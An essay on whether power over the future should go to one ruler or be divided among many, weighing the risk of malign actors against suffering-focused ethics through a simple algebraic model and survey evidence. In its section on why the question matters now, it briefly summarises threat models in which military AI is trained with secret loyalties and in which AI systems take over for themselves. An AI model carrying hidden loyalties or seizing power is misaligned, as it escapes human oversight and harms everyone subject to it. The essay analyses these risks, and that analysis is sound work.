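# One Ruler Who Might Be Malign, or Many Power Holders of Whom Some Surely Are

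## The two options and the terms for comparing them

Humanity may one day settle other star systems, and someone will then decide how to use their stars and energy. One question about the long-term future is how many people should make that decision. A single ruler or small group could hold all the power, or many owners could each hold a part. Both arrangements are dangerous for people who care most about preventing extreme suffering, because a single ruler might be cruel and some of the many owners almost certainly will be.

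Suppose eight billion people are alive when humanity decides who gets the reachable stars. One option gives everything to a single person. The other gives each person an equal share to use without anyone's permission. Suppose also, for illustration, that one person in a thousand is a sadist who would use their share to make others suffer. Under the equal split, eight million sadists would together control a thousandth of the stars. Under a single owner, sadists would probably control none of the stars, but if the owner were a sadist, that one person would control all of them.

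If a lottery picks the single owner, sadists hold a thousandth on average under either arrangement, so a preference for one has to rest on something else. One consideration is that few paths to supreme power resemble a lottery. Another is that the eight million sadists among many owners might come to hold more than their thousandth. A third is whether a small but certain horror is better or worse than a slim chance of a total one.

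The usual word for a world with one power at the top is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere.

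Concentration is a narrower term. It means that one person or one tightly knit group controls the long-term future. Under division, many independent power holders each control a share of the future's resources. A power holder is anyone whose values decide how some share is used. A singleton is compatible with either concentration or division. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of independent agents and only enforce a few background conditions. For example, a world of billions of owners under an authority that does little more than forbid torture is both a singleton and a case of division.

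### Malice and its neighbors

A malign actor is a power holder who would use resources to create severe suffering, out of sadism, vengefulness or ideology. For example, a ruler might keep digital copies of old rivals running forever to punish them. Ideology is the least familiar of these motives. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics by three traits that draw on the academic concepts of dogmatism, tribalism and totalitarianism. It uses "fanaticism" rather than "extremism" because extremists are usually at the edge of society, and the risk also includes hatreds that become mainstream and take over a state.

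Most suffering comes from selfishness, indifference or error rather than malice. A selfish ruler might take every galaxy for palaces and pleasures, leaving everyone else with nothing, without tormenting anybody. The standard example of indifference is factory farming. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports that by 2020 meat production killed about 70 billion land animals a year, yet the people who buy the meat do not want the animals to suffer. An example of error would be a scientist who runs detailed simulations of evolution in the sincere but mistaken belief that the simulated animals feel nothing.

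DiGiovanni sorts the possible causes of vast suffering in a similar way. Incidental suffering would be a side effect of large projects with other aims. Powerful agents would cause agential suffering intentionally, so malign actors belong in this category. Natural suffering, like that of wild animals, would occur without anyone's intervention.

Separating malice from indifference matters because the remedies differ. An indifferent owner will accept a painless substitute if it costs no more, but a sadist won't, because he wants the pain itself. The distinction also limits what we can learn from comparing malign actors, because indifference may well cause more suffering than malice, and a selfish ruler and a selfish crowd could run the same farms.

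### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni quotes an earlier wording, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts." The definition does not depend on how everyone else fares. In the case above, the suffering in the sadists' thousandth of the stars would easily meet it, even if the other 999 parts held only happy lives.

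Moral views disagree about how much that thousandth should count against the happiness around it. Downside-focused views give practical priority to preventing very bad outcomes over creating very good ones, while upside-focused views give the most weight to securing a future of vast flourishing. Because the priority is practical, a person's view of the facts can decide which camp they fall into. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering are exactly symmetrical could still be downside-focused if they concluded that preventing catastrophes is easier than building utopias. Upside-focused people think the other camp is too ready to give up countless happy lives to avoid some misery. Downside-focused people object that their opponents are too ready to accept extreme misery for the sake of something grand.

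Several views lead to a downside-focused position, and DiGiovanni distinguishes them by how they treat happiness. On some, suffering weighs more than happiness, so an act that adds to suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. Lexical negative utilitarianism holds that no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. The Asymmetry holds that it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one. These views may disagree about whether one ruler or many would be better. Someone with the lexical view would compare the two options only by the expected amount of the worst suffering, however well the 999 parts go.

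Total control by a malign actor could be worse than human extinction, even on views that are not downside-focused. Extinction loses all the good that the future might have held, but human beings then add no further suffering to the universe. A malign ruler loses the same good and also uses the stars' resources to produce misery. Many upside-focused people accept that a future of hellish lives is worse than no future. They dispute how far the worst future lies below extinction compared with how far the best one lies above it. That ratio is the exchange rate, and people's estimates of it vary enormously.

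### Why people are discussing the choice now

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Even a tyrant has to keep enough soldiers from refusing to fire and enough workers from going on strike. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. It notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who leads an undertaking of that size has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable, but would not have to convince AI systems that do what their owner tells them.

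80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, each of which could help the others. The first is an outright seizure of power. Developers might build military AI systems to obey one official instead of the law, or train secret loyalties into them. Small forces have seized power even without a technological edge. 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, and 60 removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. The second route is wealth. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the world combined, or claim resources in space before anyone else could. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also warns that claiming unowned resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one. The third route is influence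 over what people know. Biased AI advisers and personally tailored persuasion could leave most people unable to see what was happening, let alone organize against it.

Such a regime would be hard to undo. 80,000 Hours argues that if the economy and the army were automated, the public could not resist by withholding labor or using force. A government run by AI systems could preserve a ruler's values indefinitely after the ruler's death, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

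None of this has to happen. The feedback loop of AI systems improving AI systems may turn out to be weak, in which case rivals would catch up. Voters, courts and other companies have power today and will try to keep it. A would-be usurper might not trust the AI to stay loyal. 80,000 Hours also grants that concentration would have benefits, because a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and a world with one power would have no great-power wars. It still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though it describes parts of its reasoning about the harms as brittle.

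The other half of the debate concerns property. In the past, a rich family that accumulated capital ran into a limit, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation removes this limit. Robots would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would climb toward 100 percent. Almost everything would then end up with those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, especially those who save the most and invest the best. In his summary of the essay, Patel describes the descendants of today's AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". The essay argues that only a steep worldwide tax on capital would prevent this concentration.

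A plan for sharing out those galaxies followed in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues for the AI Futures Project, is mainly a proposal to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it as a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until at least 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement discuss space. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main scenario because they feared policymakers in Washington would balk at galaxy auctions. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the idea as distributing claims to cosmic resources broadly and then letting people sell them. One reader calculated that each person would start with about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

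Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that anyone would honor such claims. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, he asks why private property should survive at the scale of galaxies when governments do not reliably respect it on Earth. He adds that it is odd to assume they will respect it in an essay that calls for aggressive taxes on wealth. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who called the assumption "huge, bizarre, and unflagged." The objection is that a title deed is worth something only while someone with enough force backs it, and a superintelligence, or whoever commands one, would have more force than any court. The best reply is that if AI systems keep following rules that companies and governments have agreed on, the people in charge during the transition will mostly own property and will want to keep the system that protects it.

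This objection is serious for claims to own galaxies, but it matters less when comparing one ruler with many. If property rights fail because one group's AI overpowers everyone else's, power becomes concentrated. If they fail because AI systems take over for themselves, those systems are the power holders, and it still matters whether there is one or many and whether any are malign.

Alexander plays down the whole worry in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026), where he calls rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for all. He says readers will be fine even then, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so at worst they will get a moon in one of his galaxies. This reassurance depends entirely on which oligarch is in power.

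### From one holder to billions

Concentration and division are the ends of a scale. A small council, the shareholders of one company and the citizens of one dominant country fall between the lone ruler and the eight billion owners. *The value of moral diversity*, another Forethought essay, says a coup could leave power with a few people in AI laboratories or governments. Automation could leave it with the owners of capital, and the rise of one country over the others could leave it with that country's citizens or its rulers. Having fewer holders probably means fewer value systems, while having more raises the chance that at least one is what Forethought calls a "destroyer," someone motivated to destroy a lot of value, though the essay rates it somewhat unlikely that a single actor could do so alone.

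The number of power holders does not determine where an arrangement falls on this scale. If a council of ten with one sadist decides everything by majority vote, power is concentrated, and the other nine can outvote the sadist, but six sadists would control the whole universe. If the ten instead split the stars and each rules a share independently, power is divided, and the one sadist keeps a tenth permanently.

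Positions can also shift. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares tradable space claims to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold them cheap, and within a decade a few owners had control. The reader who did the arithmetic on Plan A expects otherwise, arguing that there would not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Nobody has tested either prediction, but the Russian case gives some reason to doubt that an initially equal split would stay equal.

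The argument for dividing power as insurance against a malign ruler goes back to Bostrom. When one state among many turns bad, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake or invade it, and better-run neighbors can inspire a revolt. A bad singleton faces none of these checks and might last forever. If power is divided, malign people will hold some of it but are very unlikely to hold all of it.

The contrary intuition is that only concentration offers a real chance of a future with no malign actors in power. Billions of independent owners will include some. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that even if each star system has only a tiny chance of going badly wrong, across billions of galaxies it becomes "a statistical inevitability," and that if stars are easier to defend than to attack, the neighbors may be unable to stop what goes on there. One decent ruler could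 ensure that nobody anywhere has the means to do such harm. But getting a decent ruler is difficult, and 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power will have other bad traits.

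## Comparing a chance of total malign control with a certain malign share

The simple algebraic model below illustrates what the choice between one ruler and many owners depends on. It was devised for this comparison rather than taken from the literature, and its numbers are examples, not estimates.

### A value for each option

If the people in charge use every star in reach for good, the future is wholly benign and has a value of +1. If they use every star to inflict suffering, the future is wholly malign and has a value of −k. If they produce nothing that matters much either way, the future is indifferent and has a value of 0, the same as an empty universe.

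When the exchange rate k is 1, the malign future is as bad as the benign one is good, so a coin toss between them is worth nothing on average. When k is 100, a gamble between them is worth taking only if the benign future is more than 100 times as likely as the malign one.

Under concentration, one controller decides which of the three futures happens. Call the chance that this controller is benign b, and the chance that the controller is malign s. The average value is then:

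Value of concentration = b − k·s

Under division, the three kinds of future exist side by side, each in its own part of space. Let g be the fraction of resources that ends up serving the good, which can differ from the fraction of owners who are benign because owners trade. Let m be the fraction of resources that malign actors hold, and let e be the fraction of their intended harm that they manage to do. If nobody interferes, e is 1, and if a ban stops 99 percent of the harm, e is 0.01. Let t be the fraction of resources that goes into executed threats, meaning harm that someone carries out because the target of a threat did not give in. This is separate from m because owners who are merely greedy could also make threats.

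Value of division = g − k·(e·m + t)

Suppose a single ruler would have a 50 percent chance of being benign and a 2 percent chance of being malign. Suppose also that division would put 30 percent of the stars to good use, leave 1 percent with malign actors whom nobody stops, and involve no threats. At k = 10, concentration is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and division is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. At k = 100, concentration is worth −1.5 and division −0.7, so both are worse than an empty universe, but division is less bad.

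The effect of t is easy to underrate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that if bads weigh more heavily than goods, executed threats could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. With k = 100 and g = 30 percent, threats that used 0.3 percent of all resources would cancel all the good.

### Why a random ruler and an equal split tie

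If the lottery picks the ruler from the same people who would otherwise share the stars, then s = m. If, in addition, the owners would not trade (so b = g), nobody would stop the malign owners, and nobody would carry out threats, both formulas reduce to b − k·m.

The two options are worth the same at every exchange rate. With b = 30 percent and m = 0.1 percent, each is worth 0.299 at k = 1 and −0.7 at k = 1,000. Someone who moves from the lower k to the higher one because they care more about suffering becomes far more pessimistic about the future, but that alone gives them no reason to prefer either one ruler or many owners.

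Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision, calls this kind of lottery random dictatorship. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, described it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and adopting whatever that ballot ranks first. He wanted to know which voting methods never reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. Random dictatorship is one such method, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter will want it to be honest. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, any method that never rewards misreporting and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other must be a lottery over dictators. He still listed the hat among his "unattractive" examples.

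Under random dictatorship, a group with 1 percent of the ballots has a 1 percent chance of getting everything it wants. Under an equal split, it certainly gets 1 percent of what it wants. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) treats these as the same mathematical object. A "mixture" in its model can be a lottery over outcomes, a division of time between them, or a division of money, such as a city splitting its funds between a library, a sports center and a concert hall. Each person's satisfaction is the total share that goes to outcomes they like, so a certain tenth of the budget counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of all of it. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) also treats a lottery over candidates as a special case of dividing a budget.

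Aziz and his coauthors also define a fairness condition that gives any group of like-minded people an influence at least proportional to its size. If a tenth of the voters have identical preferences, they must like the outcome at least a tenth of the time. This protects a minority who want television in their own language, but it would also guarantee one star in a hundred to a sadistic 1 percent. Anyone who wants e to be less than 1 has to deny malign owners that guarantee.

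### How trade breaks the tie

The tie depends on b and g being equal, and trade can make them very different. Gibbard gives a simple reason. Suppose two people each have an even chance of ruling, and each values their own favorite outcome at 1, the other's favorite at 0, and some compromise at 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would rather have the compromise for certain. He used a general version of this example to prove that a lottery over dictators can always be worse for everyone than some other outcome.

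Later writers also compare a deal with a random draw, or with a fight that somebody will win outright. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus know that a policy will be chosen at random if they cannot agree, so each compares any proposal with the average result of the draw. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups with different values, including people who want to reduce suffering, may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for total victory.

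A bargain of this kind has to be made before the draw, because a ruler who already owns everything has no need to offer anything for anyone's agreement. Owners of separate shares can still bargain afterward, since they have something to offer each other.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives a more extreme example. A million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilizations. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all agree to build civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. If one of these people controlled all million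 galaxies, they would do best by their own values to fill every galaxy with copies. If the civilizations are what is good and the copies are worth nothing, then g is 1 with full cooperation and b is 0, even though people have the same values in both cases.

However, each owner would prefer to keep making copies while the others build civilizations. Forethought thinks this free-rider problem is hard to solve by voluntary contract and may require a government with the power to tax. Charity already has a smaller version of the problem. Donors usually choose their causes separately, and *Funding Public Projects* (2020) notes that they overlook causes they share, although coordination could leave all of them better satisfied.

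Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives another example, an imagined auction of space. Most people are "easygoers", who want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. A few "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, and a few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a random sole ruler has a 0.01 percent chance of being a bodhisattva. Among millions of owners, the bodhisattvas can expect about half of the distant galaxies, because the easygoers give them up cheaply. Once there are enough owners to expect at least one bodhisattva or rival, adding more makes the result more predictable but leaves its average unchanged, which is the same kind of tie as the one above.

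None of this guarantees that g is larger than b. Forethought expects little gain from trade between people who want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes, such as the worship of two different gods. Most people could also share a bad goal, and Forethought mentions sadism as a possibility. Concentration would have the advantage if the ruler came from an unusually good group, or if owners wasted their shares in quarrels that a single ruler would avoid.

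### How safe the single ruler has to be

Setting the two values side by side and solving for s gives a break-even condition. Concentration is better only if:

s < e·m + t + (b − g)/k

The right-hand side is the highest chance of a malign ruler at which concentration would still be better than division. It is the sum of e·m + t, the harm that division would bring anyway, and (b − g)/k, which allows for any extra good the single ruler can be expected to do. This allowance shrinks as k grows, because the extra good then offsets less suffering.

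Suppose m = 1 percent, b = 50 percent and g = 30 percent, with e = 1 and t = 0. For someone who weighs good and bad futures equally (k = 1), the limit on s is 21 percent, so they could prefer a ruler who was twenty times as likely to be malign as a random person. The limit falls to 3 percent at k = 10 and to 1.2 percent at k = 100, which is only slightly above the 1 percent chance that a random person is malign.

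The limit falls much further if division comes with a ban that works, to 0.21 percent with e = 0.01 and k = 100. The single ruler would have to be about a fifth as likely to be malign as someone picked at random, even though this ruler is much more likely to do good than the owners. A method of choosing rulers that screened out four in five malign candidates would be impressive, and people who seize power are unlikely to have gone through one.

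So far, giving more weight to suffering, by raising k, has counted against concentration. It counts in favor of concentration if b is only 20 percent, which makes the ruler less likely to do good with the stars than the many owners are. At k = 1, division wins even against a ruler who is certain not to be malign. At k = 10, such a ruler ties with division. At k = 100, concentration wins if s is below 0.9 percent.

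| Exchange rate | b = 50%, e = 1 | b = 50%, e = 0.01 | b = 20%, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 21% | 20.01% | never better |
| k = 10 | 3% | 2.01% | 0% |
| k = 100 | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.9% |
| k without limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

*Highest chance of a malign ruler at which concentration is still at least as good as division, with m = 1%, g = 30% and t = 0.*

The reversal happens because a higher k makes the good count for less, which weakens the case for whichever option offers more of it. That option was concentration under the ruler in the first case and division among the owners in the last. As k grows without limit, the result depends only on how s compares with e·m + t, as it does on the lexical view.

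The exchange rate k affects the choice only when one option offers more good and the other less malice. With b = 50 percent and s = 2 percent, the ruler offers more good but also more malice, and the preference switches from concentration to division as k rises past 20. With b = 20 percent and s = 0.5 percent, it switches from division to concentration at the same point. But if b is 50 percent and s is 0.5 percent, concentration is better at every k, and if b is 20 percent and s is 2 percent, division is. In these last two cases, people who disagree about the exchange rate would still agree on whether to concentrate or divide power.

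### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats each owner's character as independent of the others', which is plainly false for small groups. Forethought points out that a few people who seize power together will probably be close-knit and come from similar backgrounds, such as the staff of one AI laboratory. But the tie does not depend on independence. If ten colleagues are so alike that either all or none of them are malign, the malign share will be everything or nothing, and its average will still be m. Independence makes a malign share near-certain without changing its expected size.

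Valuing an indifferent future at 0 is a more serious simplification, because people who do not care about suffering can cause a great deal of it. If an indifferent future held 1 percent as much suffering as a wholly malign one, it would be worth −1 at k = 100. In the example with the effective ban, division leaves 69 percent of the stars with indifferent owners, while a single ruler has just under a 50 percent chance of being indifferent, so the limit on s rises from 0.21 percent to about 0.40 percent. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore still has a reason to want benign people in power, since they would also prevent suffering caused by carelessness.

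The least believable assumption is that nothing changes over time. Under division, ownership would drift toward the biggest savers. Forethought notes that these may include altruists, but that patient people don't necessarily have good values, and a patient sadist's share would grow too. Under concentration, rulers might change their minds or have successors. If a new lottery chose a ruler every century, each outlook would end up with a share of time, which is one of the forms a mixture can take in *Fair mixing*, and the tie would return. But a malign ruler would have little reason to hold the next lottery. The formulas still work under change if b, s, g and m are averages over the whole future rather than values on the first day, though those averages are much harder to estimate.

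The assumption most likely to undermine the formulas is that value is proportional to resources. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) commented that choosing fewer people at random only widens the range of results, which is bad if trade makes the first tenth of power in good hands worth more than the next. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had in mind, but Moorhouse cautioned that there may be particular ways of creating a lot of disvalue, in which case the expected amount of bad could grow with the number of actors much as the good does. The model can allow for this effect of trade by setting g higher than b, but it cannot represent a view on which suffering matters more or less than in proportion to its amount, or on which a gamble is worse than its average.

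## How much happiness outweighs how much suffering

Two people can arrive at the same exchange rate k for very different reasons. One may think that suffering matters more than happiness. The other may think they matter equally, but that a cruel owner would get far more suffering out of a star than a kind owner would get happiness. Writing k as a product keeps these reasons apart:

k = moral weight × production ratio

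The moral weight is how much a unit of suffering counts compared with a unit of happiness. The production ratio is the suffering malign owners would produce with a given quantity of resources, divided by the happiness benign owners would produce with the same quantity.

Suppose Maria gives happiness and suffering equal weight. She expects a benign ruler to build a civilization for people much like us, with cities, forests and plenty of room, and to support ten billion of them around each star. She expects a sadist, who needs none of this, to use the energy of one star to run a trillion simulated victims, each as miserable as the people in the other future are happy. Her moral weight is 1 and her production ratio is 100, so her k is 100. Someone who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness would have a k of only 1 if sadists would produce a tenth as much suffering as benign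 rulers would produce happiness, perhaps because the sadists would spend their energy on tormenting a few old enemies in elaborate ways.

### Normative and expected ratios

The researcher David Althaus uses a similar pair of numbers. The normative ratio is how much more important someone thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. The expected ratio is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. The further someone's expected ratio exceeds their normative ratio, the more reason they have to prevent human extinction. If their normative ratio is higher, they have more reason to prevent the worst futures, or to improve the future without making human survival more likely.

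The normative ratio is another name for the moral weight. The expected ratio differs from the production ratio because it also depends on who is likely to be in charge. The earlier ruler had a 50 percent chance of being benign and a 2 percent chance of being malign. If the production ratio is 10, this ruler produces on average 0.5 units of happiness for every 0.2 units of suffering, so the expected ratio is 2.5. Someone with a moral weight of 1 would judge the future under this ruler better than an empty universe, and someone with a moral weight of 10 would judge it worse, which matches the earlier results for k = 10 and k = 100.

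To measure someone's normative ratio, Althaus proposes asking them about an imaginary world. In it, X people live in a utopia free of involuntary suffering, where everyone is kind and intelligent, and 100 other people are in extreme suffering. The person is asked for the smallest X at which they would create this world. Someone who answers 10,000 requires a hundred happy lives for each life of extreme suffering.

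Althaus warns that people's answers will depend on the wording. They may answer differently if they would be preserving the world rather than creating it, or if the same person would experience both the good and the bad. Their answers also depend on the kind of suffering. In his example, Anna wants many years of flourishing to make up for one minute of torture but only an hour to make up for a week of depression, so no single number describes her trade-offs. The torture question is more relevant to comparing rulers, because torture is what malign actors would set out to produce. Althaus grants that many people would make up their numbers, but he thinks reasoning from made-up numbers is often better than making up the whole decision.

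### Where the main views fall

Classical utilitarianism counts equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, so its moral weight is 1 and k equals the production ratio. Negative utilitarianism gives suffering more weight. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord sorted its versions by how much more weight they give it. The weak version counts both but gives suffering more weight, which usually makes k finite. With a moral weight of 10 and Maria's production ratio, k would be 1,000.

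On the absolute version of negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so a wholly benign future is worth no more than an empty universe and there is no finite k. Ord imagines a utopia about to lose almost all its joy, leaving people with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this as long as nobody suffered. Lexical views, on which no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, have no finite k either.

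Someone with a moral weight of 1 can still put suffering first for practical reasons, and Ord thinks this perfectly reasonable.

### Arguments for a heavy weight

The usual arguments start from cases where people refuse to let happiness make up for suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes two planets. One is empty, and a visitor could fill it with a million happy beings. On the other, a thousand beings live in misery, and the visitor could give them the means to live happily. If they had time for only one trip, many people would choose to help the thousand.

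A second case offers a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would choose the torture and the bliss. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that accepting a bargain for yourself does not show that you may make it for others. On a hot beach, you might walk barefoot over burning sand because the swim will be worth it. But suppose you control a supercomputer that creates separate moments of experience, and you could use a tenth of its power for moments of burning sand and the rest for moments of swimming. No expectation or memory would connect the pain to the swimming. It is much less clear that this would be worth doing, since whoever feels the pain gets nothing in return. A universe with some malign owners would be like the supercomputer, because their victims would not be the people living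 happily elsewhere.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* also argues that relieving suffering is more urgent than creating happiness, because someone in agony needs help, while a happy being who is never created doesn't exist to miss the happiness.

These cases support giving suffering a heavy weight but don't show how heavy it should be. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument for a stronger claim, that some lives are so terrible that no number of happy lives can make up for adding even one. He starts from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives would outweigh any population of happy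 ones. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

The first step goes from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second step compares that one life with a happy population of any size. By the second claim, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh that population. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy population too.

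Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its most serious drawback is that it seems to favor the extinction of all sentient life, since a long future will almost certainly include at least one tortured life. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* points out that the argument is only about how terrible lives weigh against good ones. A person could accept it and still count murder as an evil on the same scale as torture, or expect humanity to prevent more suffering than it causes.

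Anyone with a finite k for torture has to reject one of the premises. Those who put a finite number on every life and add up the numbers have already rejected the first, because enough small negatives will exceed any large one. They must accept that a vast crowd with slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people in agony. Mogensen also considers rejecting the second premise and holding that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. That would still allow a finite exchange rate between the best lives and the worst, which is what k is supposed to measure.

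### Arguments against it

Ord's main objection starts from ordinary choices in which people accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, such as sprinting for the bus to get to the theater on time or staying hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by the effect on their own well-being. If suffering has ten times the moral weight, it counts for 50 and the happiness for 10. The exchange would then be morally bad even though it leaves everyone better off, which Ord finds absurd.

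Ord's objection to weak negative utilitarianism works best when the people who suffer are also the people who benefit. Someone could avoid it by giving suffering extra weight only when the happiness goes to different people. That view would no longer be weak negative utilitarianism as Ord describes it, but its weighting is the one that matters when a sadist owns one galaxy and happy people live in the next.

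Ord also suspects that intuitions about suffering often reflect other concerns. In the two-planets case, the thousand beings are worse off than anyone else, and they already exist. We may want to help them because we give priority to the worst off, or because we doubt that creating new people does any good. He suggests asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would help the wretched person, you were at least partly concerned with who is worse off.

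The test is fair, but it does little to lower k. Giving priority to the worst off would make a wholly malign future count for more, since everyone in it would be wretched, and a wholly benign future would count for less if we doubt the value of creating happy people, because nearly everyone in it would be a new person. Either consideration gives a high k for distant galaxies, even if suffering has no special weight of its own.

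In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, the city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Readers tend to sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong of using the child. When he imagines her in a far-off country, with the city's happiness no longer dependent on her misery, he no longer feels that saving her would justify destroying the city. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the child's suffering is horrific but far from the worst possible.

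### What people say in surveys

The most direct evidence on ordinary opinion comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some of these people always felt extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 75 percent, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants gave almost the same answer when asked what share of each person's life would have to be happy.

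The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love. So in another experiment, with 278 people, the researchers described mild feelings and stated that the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense, so that an hour of each would leave a person feeling that the whole experience had been neutral. The average answers fell to 62 percent for people and 60 percent for time, or about 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 percent, which is what someone with a moral weight of 1 would say.

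A third experiment, with 356 people, gives some reason to distrust the numbers. Caviola and colleagues gave participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. If some people suffered extremely and the rest were mildly happy, someone who took the scale literally and weighed both sides equally would want about 99 percent to be happy. The average answer was 82 percent. If some people were extremely happy and the rest suffered mildly, 1 percent happy should be enough, but the average answer was 62 percent. Participants adjusted their answers in the right direction but by far too little, so a ratio such as 3 to 1 is a poor guide to how they weigh suffering.

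The asymmetry disappeared when the researchers asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. Participants thought an extremely happy person would improve the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one would worsen it. People on both sides of the debate therefore cite the study. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* reports the symmetrical result, while the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* relies on the asymmetrical ones.

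David Reinstein summarizes two expert reviews of the study. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suggests that the wording could have produced the asymmetry. People may want a clear majority of happy lives before they call a world positive, and might want an equally clear majority of unhappy lives before they call it negative. Asking the question both ways would settle this, but Reinstein looked for follow-up work and found none. The other reviewer objects to the claim that "people believe" in some ratio, because an average of very different moral positions may not be anyone's view.

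Other questions have produced much higher ratios. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people said how many happy lives it would take for them to press a button that created a new world. Center for Reducing Suffering gives the result as roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues describe an older pilot in which 14 people could give one person a minute of intense pain and another ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and none would do it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure would instead go to separate people for one minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

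Reducing Suffering's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* reports that almost half of 99 respondents would not themselves endure one minute of burning for any number of extra happy years. Tomasik calls his 2015 survey a quick initial test.

The answers range from near equality to refusal, much as one would expect from Althaus's warning about wording. Pressing a button makes a person responsible for the pain, and many people think it wrong to cause harm even for a good result. That may partly explain why people answer differently when asked to judge a world than when asked to create one. The choice between one ruler and many shares something with both questions, because it is an act but only affects the chances that someone else will do harm.

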